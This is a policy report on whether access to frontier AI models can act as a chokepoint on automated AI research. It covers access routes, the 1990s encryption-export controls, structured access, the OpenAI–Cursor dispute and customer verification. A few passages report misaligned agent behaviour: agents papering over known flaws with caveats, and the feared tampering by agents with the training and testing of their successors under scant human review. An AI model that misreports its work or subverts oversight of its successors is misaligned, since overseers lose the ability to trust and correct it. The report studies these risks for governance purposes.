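# Access to frontier models as a chokepoint on AI research automation

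## AI research agents and the ways people get to use them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. During 2026, such companies have used the models for a growing share of the work of building their successors, such as writing code, launching experiments and monitoring training. A research agent is a model connected to the tools it needs for this work. Automated AI research is the use of research agents to improve AI systems, whether or not a person directs each step.

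Most people who use a frontier model don't have a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to servers that the developer controls, and the developer can refuse them. So a few companies already decide who may use the most capable research agents and for what. It is one question whether those decisions could keep the agents from particular outsiders, and another whether they could slow automated AI research as a whole, including the developers' own work.

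### How a research agent works

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program shows the model an enormous amount of data, scores its guesses and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Training runs on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking anyone else.

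On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, ordinary software that gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The harness finds the commands in the model's output, runs them on a computer and feeds the results back as new input. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hours.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a small language model would learn arithmetic faster if its training data put short sums before long ones. The example is invented, but the steps are ordinary. She types the idea to the agent, which turns it into a testable hypothesis that, with the same data and number of training steps, the model that sees short sums first will get more unseen problems right. The agent writes one script to sort the data, another to shuffle it for comparison, and a test to score both models. Then it requests chips on the company's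 cluster and launches two training runs. After an hour, one run crashes for lack of memory. The agent reads the error log, halves the batch size for both runs to keep the comparison fair, and starts again. The final scores are 71% for the sorted data and 69% for the shuffled data. The two-point difference could easily be luck, so a good agent proposes repeating both runs from several random starting points, whereas a poor one reports the difference as a discovery.

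OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of the company's own agents into six phases defined by the research institute Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Between January and August 2026, agent use grew in every kind of research work OpenAI tracked, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

Running an AI research agent takes model weights, a harness and chips. The harness is the easiest to get, since a competent programmer can write a serviceable one or download one for free. Chips are needed both to run the model and to run the experiments it launches. Running the model alone is expensive. According to OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 of agent work a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at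 the 90th percentile used $23,000.

### Ways to reach one

Somebody who wants a frontier research agent has roughly five options.

- Work for the developer. Staff can use new models months before release, and in bulk: Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026, a figure that Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, took from the company's own reporting.
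- Buy the service. The customer sends requests through an app or an API (a connection that lets one program call another) and gets answers back. The weights stay with the developer, who can log the requests, refuse some of them or close the account.
- Download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. The user has to find chips and a harness but needs nobody's continuing permission. The best of these models have so far trailed the best closed ones.
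- Copy a closed model through its outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, so that it picks up some of the other's abilities.
- Steal the weights, by breaking into the developer's systems or with the help of an insider.

The last two are current concerns in Washington policy circles. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Progress think tank, recommended that the US government help companies counter distillation and draw up security guidelines against weight theft.

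To estimate roughly how much its researchers value access to frontier coding agents, OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These trades were hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells the product. Still, 40% of a team is a lot to offer for a tool that most of them barely used at the start of the year.

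### How far automation had gone by November 2026

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is less demanding than the name suggests. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

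In the November figures, the agents' estimated rate of unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. In the arithmetic example, the agent would have been most reliable at monitoring the training runs (79% success) and much less reliable at launching them (35%). Agents succeeded only a quarter of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI cautioned that some of the overall gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. TechRadar reported in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

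Anthropic has an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude leads. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. The share that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, which means it does large chunks under close direction. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason to trust the direction of the trend more than the exact percentages.

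Outsiders ran a harder test in July 2026. Peter Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, took two unpublished AI papers, had their authors write down the main research questions, and set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to answer them. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars of credit and their own computing power. The original authors reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's account published by AI as Normal Technology, attributes the failure mostly to poor judgement. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never really changed course. Both stopped with more than half of their credit unspent. When their own automated reviews found serious flaws, they added caveats instead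 of fixing the flaws.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. They may also have favoured their own approach to the question. Fist and colleagues cite a result that points the other way. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. A difference between the tasks helps reconcile these findings. The safety problem gave the models a score to raise, while the Princeton team's questions required the agents to work out for themselves what a good answer would be.

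There are signs that AI agents are starting to contribute research ideas too. OpenAI's pre-training researchers, who handle the first and largest stage of training, said people came up with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights, Infobae reported.

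A company can automate many tasks without getting better models any sooner, if the remaining tasks are the slow ones. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. The speed of progress therefore has to be measured separately, and the best available measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment on 5 November. The blogger thezvi reproduced the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). On an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that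 the rate of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Infobae, in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), reported a very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI.

The doubling may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program can grade, as Chan and Huamani noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Agents already do best on these tasks. Anthropic also had the right to redact the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive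 and might show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the cuts leave everyone else taking METR's word for the central number.

In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two later documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the judgement uncertain. The next day, it declared in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic's claim of a doubling is therefore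 still partly a forecast. METR is more willing to say the doubling has happened. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI has reported no such jump. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. That is about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the field since late 2024. This suggests that heavy use of research agents does not always double a company's pace, though the two companies' measures may differ too much to compare.

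### Why some people want it controlled

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI development. One worry is that if dangerous abilities, such as help with designing a virus, arrive sooner, defenders will have less time to prepare, and some defences are slow to build however capable the models become. Pistillo and colleagues also fear that a company will unknowingly hand its research to agents with aims of their own, which could then tamper with the training and testing of their successors. They calculate that people already review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. Power could also become concentrated, since a company whose private models are far ahead of anything the public can use might gain a large economic advantage, or an edge in hacking and persuasion.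 Fist and colleagues find these risks hard to evaluate on present evidence but serious enough to prepare for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone further and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Much of this concerns what developers do with their own agents, and denying outsiders access could concentrate power further.

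## What a chokepoint requires, and the argument that model access is one

A developer can close a customer's account in a few minutes, but this deprives the customer of the model's capabilities only if no rival sells an equally good one. If a rival does, the customer can switch in an afternoon.

A chokepoint is a point of supply that users cannot get around and whose holder can refuse to serve them. The political scientist Henry Farrell, interviewed in Japan SPOTLIGHT's *What Is Weaponized Interdependence?* (2023), uses the word only for things that people can't easily get elsewhere. His clearest case is dollar clearing, the system through which banks settle payments in US dollars. A bank that the US government shuts out of it stops being a global bank. Australian coal doesn't qualify, because if Australia refused to sell to China, Chinese companies would buy coal from someone else at a higher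 price.

A scarce input is a chokepoint only if someone outside controls its supply. Anthropic's agents now produce code faster than people can check it, and the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes human review as a new bottleneck. This slows Anthropic down, but no outsider controls the supply of reviewers, so a government that wanted to use the bottleneck against the company would have no supplier to give orders to.

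A chokepoint also differs from a head start, which runs out whatever its holder does. Early in the covid pandemic, China kept the masks it made for its own people. Farrell doubts that it could have used them to extract concessions for long, because any country that bought the right machines and material could soon make its own. Wilse-Samson's *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure* therefore counts a long wait for alternative capacity among the conditions for a strategic chokepoint, along with concentrated production, difficult substitution and importance to downstream industries. How long the wait must be depends on what the time is needed for. A four-month delay is enough for a software company that needs three months to fix its security holes, but is of little use to a government that needs two years to stockpile vaccines.

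A supplier can also dominate its market and still have little power over a customer who can reach the same goal by another route. Dallas (2024) argues that US controls on chipmaking tools work only if China needs the finished chips to achieve its goals. An AI laboratory that loses its research agents still has its researchers, its chips and whatever older models it can run.

### Encryption in the 1990s

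The US export controls on encryption software are the best-known attempt to hold a chokepoint on software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the US government classed it as a munition, and companies needed a licence for each export. A 1992 deal sped up approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could crack in about a month. (Each extra bit doubles the work.)

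Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002), judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. American companies dominated the world market, so rules binding them covered most of the supply. The typical American computer company also made more than half its sales abroad, and building two versions of a product was expensive, so the controls limited strong encryption at home too.

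Then both the method and the code spread abroad. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in 1976 (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). By the mid-1990s, buyers around the world could readily get foreign-made encryption. If an open-source operating system left the US without encryption, programmers abroad could add it. In 1997, Hoffman and two lawyers for the encryption company PGP came up with a plan to print the company's complete source code as a book, because they thought export law couldn't restrict a book (Hoffman, *The History of Code is Free Speech*, 2020). American companies meanwhile faced billions of dollars in lost sales. In September 1999 the White House announced the end of nearly all export restrictions on retail encryption products.

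The government could refuse a licence until the end, but refusal no longer kept encryption from anyone. Officials had known this problem for decades as "foreign availability". In 1969 Congress first recommended that they consider the foreign availability of a controlled item, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

A hosted model is harder to take out of the country than a program like PGP. A copy of PGP could run indefinitely on an ordinary computer, whereas an API customer receives only the model's answers and must go back to the supplier for each new one. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for customers worldwide, reportedly because a US government directive had restricted them to US nationals. Solicitors Journal (2026) compares the episode with the 1990s and adds that anyone who obtained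 a frontier model's weights would usually need hardware on the scale of a data centre. The supplier can also see customers' requests, which the maker of an encryption program could not. Farrell and Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence*, call this sort of visibility the "panopticon effect" and distinguish it from the "chokepoint effect" of denying access.

Hosting a model protects the product, but a competitor can still work out the method and publish its own model. Solicitors Journal points out that open models keep improving on benchmarks, usually several months behind closed ones. Foreign programmers undermined the encryption controls in much the same way, by publishing encryption software of their own.

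### Exclusion and pacing

People who want to limit access to research agents may be aiming for exclusion or pacing. Exclusion means keeping the agents from particular outsiders, such as a hostile government's laboratories. Pacing means slowing AI research as a whole, including the leading developers' own work.

Suppose that agents double the speed of research at three leading developers. A fourth laboratory rents the same agents but has fewer chips for experiments, so the agents make its research only 1.5 times as fast. If all three developers close its account, the fourth laboratory falls back to its old speed. The exclusion succeeds, but the frontier moves as fast as before because the three leaders still have their agents. Suppose instead that the leaders stop using agents in their own research but continue to rent them out. This is pacing, because the frontier moves at half its previous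 speed, but it excludes nobody and the fourth laboratory starts to catch up.

The second case shows why few developers want to be the first to pause. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who the front-runner is, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. It expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

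### The argument in five premises

The case for treating model access as a chokepoint on automated AI research goes like this:

1. The best research agents speed up AI research much more than the agents that anyone can get.
2. Few suppliers hold the best agents.
3. Those suppliers can refuse a chosen user or a chosen use, and they notice when somebody evades the refusal.
4. The people they refuse cannot soon get equal capability another way.
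5. The limits bind the suppliers as well.

If the first four premises are true, the suppliers can exclude an outsider. Pacing also requires the fifth. If the first premise is false, refusing access does the outsider little harm, and if the second is false, the outsider can get access from another supplier. If the third is false, the refusal has no effect in practice, and if the fourth is false, it gives the suppliers only a temporary lead.

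Each premise can be true of one outsider and false of another, or true to a degree. The third, for instance, covers partial refusals, such as a supplier letting a customer query a model but not retrain it. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks an access decision into which group gets what kind of access to which part of a model. How far the third premise holds depends on how well developers guard their servers, check their customers and screen requests. The fourth depends on open-weight models, distillation and theft, and the fifth on what developers do with their own agents.

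### Premise 1: how much better the best agents are

The first premise is about how much faster an outsider can do research with a frontier agent than with the best agent it could still get after losing access. Most published numbers don't measure this. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, for example, compares the company with its own past. The outsider's fallback may be quite good. If the frontier agent makes research 2 times as fast and the best freely available one makes it 1.8 times as fast, losing access slows the outsider by 10%. If the free one makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the slowdown is 40%.

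Anthropic's largest figure comes from a test it repeats with every model it releases. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

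That is a remarkable improvement in eleven months, but weak evidence about research as a whole. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The task also has a fixed goal and a score, so it does not require the judgement that the agents in the Princeton team's test lacked.

The steps that don't get faster also limit the gain, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives that limit. If a step that takes up a share *p* of a project's time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if running training code takes up a fifth of a project's time, making the code 3 times as fast makes the project 1.15 times as fast. Making the code 52 times as fast raises that figure to 1.24, and infinitely fast code would raise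 it to only 1.25.

An outsider's disadvantage on this one step could be smaller still. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If scores on Anthropic's task rose at a steady exponential rate, a model four months behind Mythos Preview would have reached a speed-up of about 18. In the example, that would make the whole project 1.23 times as fast, compared with 1.24 times for Mythos Preview's speed-up of 52. This rough calculation relies on two data points and leaves out everything else a better agent would improve.

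An agent's reliability at routine work may matter a lot. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an agent that is reliable at routine work helps with most of the work that advances the field. Reliability has also improved quickly. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. An outsider limited to an agent a few months old would spend much more time correcting its mistakes. However, a Claude model did the grading, and the mix of tasks changes over time.

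Judgement seems to have improved more slowly. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The test favoured the models because Anthropic picked moments when the human could have done better. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models won about 20% of the time.

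The best agents are better than the ones a few months behind, probably by enough to matter, but how much they speed up a whole research project is still a guess. A more useful test would be to give the same project to two equally skilled teams, one with a frontier agent and the other with the best open-weight agent, and compare how long they take.

### Premise 2: how many suppliers there are

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single capability score for each model. The scores below are the best for each of nine developers as of mid-June 2026.

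| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Points behind | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | No |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | No |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | No |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | No |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | No |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | Yes |
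| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | Yes |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | No |

There are two suppliers if they must score within a point of the leader, four if within seven points, and seven if within ten. Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores have been rising by about 15 points a year, which would put Google and Meta around five months behind. The lag may be shorter, since Epoch's direct count for open-weight models found an average lag of four months with a gap of 8 points. The scores are also imprecise, as Epoch acknowledges, because developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look better than they are. The index also can't rank models that companies haven't released.

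OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since June, and a table like this goes out of date quickly. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*. These figures track individual models, so some of the changes may be between two models from the same company. Still, no model has been far enough ahead for long enough to make its owner's refusal of access decisive.

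Exclusion therefore works only if every supplier near the frontier refuses the same outsider. In June, a laboratory that lost its OpenAI account but kept its Anthropic one would have given up a third of a point. *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), reaches a similar view of Singapore, rating its exposure as extremely high for training frontier models, which only a handful of firms can do, but moderate for using them. Software that connects to several suppliers makes switching easy, and nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

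The second premise looks stronger if governments order the refusals. The four highest-scoring developers in the table are all American, so one government could order all of them to refuse the same customer. It has no such authority over the next four, which are Chinese. The encryption controls also relied on other countries' cooperation. In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of encryption export controls among its members and close trading partners, and the US adopted similar rules the following month, as Diffie and Landau describe.

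An outsider can also train its own model. Sim and colleagues think the computing power needed for a frontier model is effectively out of reach for smaller organisations and states. Catching up with last year's frontier takes much less computing power. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scores almost exactly the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computing power for training, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. If DeepSeek trained its model partly on closed models' answers, a developer without such answers would need more.

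A university group or a start-up cannot build its own substitute for a frontier model, so if a few American companies refused it access, it would be left with open-weight models. A large company or a government with thousands of chips and experienced researchers can build its own, though it would be well behind the leaders at first. It could also use the agents it already has to help with the work.

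## Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

In 2020 OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 as an online service instead of a download, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people would use an open copy to mass-produce disinformation. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) treated GPT-3 as an early example of a general approach in which users get controlled use of a model without getting the model itself.

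Under structured access, a developer has to prevent forbidden use, which it can limit by training the model to refuse or by vetting users. It also has to stop users from escaping those limits by altering the model or building their own version of it. Limiting use achieves little if users can escape the limits. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malware and then publishes the weights, anyone with some skill can retrain it to comply.

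Publishing most of a model and holding back a part doesn't work well either. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would say offensive things, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some users couldn't get it to produce any text, while others found substitute code online and got the full chatbot working. Shevlane concludes that no amount of technical information can enable only good uses. A hosted model avoids this problem because users can benefit from it without learning how to rebuild it, and the developer can limit what they do with it.

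He also considers ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own hardware. A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model works only with a secret key, or make them so sensitive to change that retraining ruins the model. He calls this "an uphill struggle", since the developer can't see what happens on somebody else's computer. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can see what users do and change the rules when it learns of a new danger.

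### What happens to a request

When a request reaches a hosted model, the server authenticates it by matching a secret key to an account, then checks the account's recent usage against a rate limit. An input filter, often a smaller model, checks whether the request is forbidden. The main model then writes its answer, an output filter checks the answer, and the server logs the exchange. If the log shows a violation, the developer can suspend the account. The developer can also withdraw a model if it is too dangerous for anyone to use.

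Shevlane was writing before research agents, about applications such as a chatbot that only answers questions about mathematics. It is fairly easy to tell when somebody uses such a chatbot for something else. It would be harder to spot a laboratory the developer would rather not serve if it opened an account under a harmless name and set agents to work for six days on a better way to train its own model. If it spent $2,400 a day, its spending would match that of the median researcher at OpenAI.

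Authentication won't stop this laboratory, because its key is valid, but a rate limit might. A cap of $240 a day would stretch the six days of work to sixty, unless the laboratory opened nine more accounts. The developer can't impose so low a cap on every customer, though, because a software company fixing its own bugs may use the model as much as the laboratory does.

Filtering is harder here than with a chatbot, because most of the requests look like ordinary programming. An agent that reads an error log and halves the batch size could be working on almost any machine-learning project. But harnesses usually resend the record of the task so far with each request, so by the third day a single request may reveal a good deal about the project. The laboratory can respond by splitting the work among agents that each see only a small piece.

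The developer can put the pieces back together from its logs, if it can read them. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of output from its GPT-6.2 Sol model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). (A token is a chunk of text, about three-quarters of a word.) At that price, $2,400 a day buys up to 240 million tokens. No person could read that much, so another model has to read the logs first and select what people review.

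Suspending the account is more useful against a long project than against a single harmful answer, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous as soon as they leave the server, while research builds up over days. If the developer catches the laboratory at the end of the second day, it prevents the remaining four days of work. However, the laboratory keeps its harness and files, its experiments continue on its own chips, and it can connect the harness to another company's model.

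Withdrawing a model is the surest measure but also the bluntest, because every customer loses access. Companies routinely retire old models this way. In June 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut off API access to GPT-5 and several other models on 11 December. According to TecAdmin, a program that still calls GPT-5 after the shutdown gets an error. A developer can also withdraw a model much faster, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

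So hosting gives a developer plenty of ways to stop a customer. It is much less help in working out which customer to stop.

### From a chat window to a download

Developers can also choose how much of a model to expose. The table orders the main forms of access from shallowest to deepest.

| Form of access | What the user can do | What it adds for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Type questions and read the answers | Ideas, explanations and code, which a person has to copy out and run |
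| API | Have a program send the requests | Agents that work for days without a person at the keyboard, many at a time |
| Token probabilities | See how likely the model rated each of several next tokens | Finer measurements of the model, and more to learn from when training another model on its answers |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Have the developer train a private copy on the user's examples | An agent adapted to the user's own code, and experiments on how training changes a frontier model |
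| Downloaded weights | Run, inspect and alter the model on their own hardware | Full study of the model's internals, removal of its safeguards, and a starting point for a new model |

Moving from the chat window to the API helps automated research the most, because a program replaces the person who was copying code back and forth. The developer loses the most control when it goes from hosting fine-tuned models to letting users download the weights, because it can't shut down a downloaded copy. A hosted fine-tuned model stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI's customers, for example, lose their fine-tuned versions of GPT-5 on the day OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 itself.

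This means a developer can rent out most of what makes a research agent useful and still be able to switch it off. It also means that withholding deeper forms of access hardly slows a laboratory that wants agents to improve its own models, since it only needs an API. Researchers studying the frontier model itself lose the most. Shevlane suggests that they could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results.

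The table is based mostly on reasoning, because few people have measured these differences. Kembery and colleagues complained in 2024 that decisions about access relied on theoretical risks and benefits, and asked companies and safety institutes to test the same model under different forms of access. They also warned that the forms may not be fully separate, since access to one part of a model can reveal something about another.

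Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, proposed that frontier companies adopt "Responsible Access Policies". A company would test what its model can do under each form of access, assess the risks from each kind of user, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking access. At the time, Anthropic had said that it should develop tiered access. OpenAI had mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties in its safety framework, without defining what made a party trusted.

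Advance commitments of this kind played no visible part in OpenAI's August 2026 decision to cut off a customer that a rival had bought. OpenAI relied on a clause in a private contract.

### OpenAI and Cursor

The customer was Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a SpaceX statement that its AI division had been training a model jointly with Cursor for months.

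Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, and Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them.

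The cut-off would have caused fairly little disruption. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of the company's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers could still have used those models inside Cursor with their own OpenAI keys or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

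The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* recounts. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams and stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs.

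Nobody outside the two companies knows what those protections are. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. TechCrunch guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX would like OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Clubic repeats both explanations as guesses.

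If OpenAI kept its word about new models, Cursor still couldn't supply Astra for about three months after its release. That delay could hurt a laboratory that depends on having the newest agents more than a distant deadline for the old ones would.

The episode is weak evidence about what a determined supplier could do, since OpenAI changed its mind before the deadline took effect, but it shows how easily a commercial refusal can become a negotiation. OpenAI also had to judge whether a competitor deserved access, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether it was acting out of caution or rivalry. Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane suggests that developers could let a neutral third party decide which uses to permit, and that governments could eventually set the rules. A government order would also make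 it harder for a supplier to relent when the customer offers better terms.

### The work that leaves the server

One objection to hosting is that it still gives customers the agent's work. Shevlane's case for hosting depends on the difference between using a tool and having the information needed to copy it. But a research agent produces information. The code it writes and its experimental results end up on the customer's computers, where the customer can keep them after the developer closes the account and pass them on to others.

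Closing a customer's account stops further gains from the model, but the customer keeps the research it has already done. If agents make its research *u* times as fast for *t* months, it completes (*u* − 1) × *t* extra months of work. A laboratory that works twice as fast for six months therefore gains six months of work.

The objection is most serious when the customer is building AI models. Structured access is supposed to stop users from making their own version of the model. Shevlane suggests quotas on queries to make it harder to train a copy on the model's answers, and some developers also hide its step-by-step reasoning. But a customer can also ask a research agent to improve the customer's own training code, which looks like any other programming job, and end up with a better model whose weights the customer holds. For most products, a developer can decide what customers may do with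 a model separately from how to stop them reproducing it, but permitting AI research may itself help the customer build a substitute.

Still, the agents' past work loses value as the field moves on. A technique that improved last year's models may be useless for next year's, and a laboratory without its agents adapts old code more slowly. If the leaders continue at twice the old speed while the laboratory returns to it, the laboratory falls further behind each month by as much as it can do in a month. Exclusion can therefore take effect immediately, even though it can't undo what the agents have already done.

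A developer could also try to keep the work on its own servers by running customers' experiments there and checking what leaves. Few laboratories would hand their training code and data to a competitor. The customer would also still want the results it is paying for. To keep results from a particular customer, the developer has to refuse the work before it begins, which requires knowing who the customer is.

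## Checking who the customer is

Customer verification means checking who a customer is, and who owns or backs it, both before and while it has access. Banks have long done this to catch money launderers, but AI developers began recently. In April 2025 OpenAI began offering its advanced models to organisations that verified their identity with a government-issued ID, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported.

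A thorough check covers the customer's identity, ownership, location and stated purpose. The developer then grants a tier of access, monitors how the customer uses it, repeats the checks periodically and removes customers who fail them. To see how much each step can establish, suppose a Beijing laboratory wants research agents from Anthropic, which refuses to serve Chinese-controlled companies. The laboratory sets up a small software company in Singapore and applies through it.

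### Before access begins

Identity is the easiest thing to check. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person shows an original government ID and may have to take a selfie for comparison. A business gives its legal name, address and sometimes a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar process, in which an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents.

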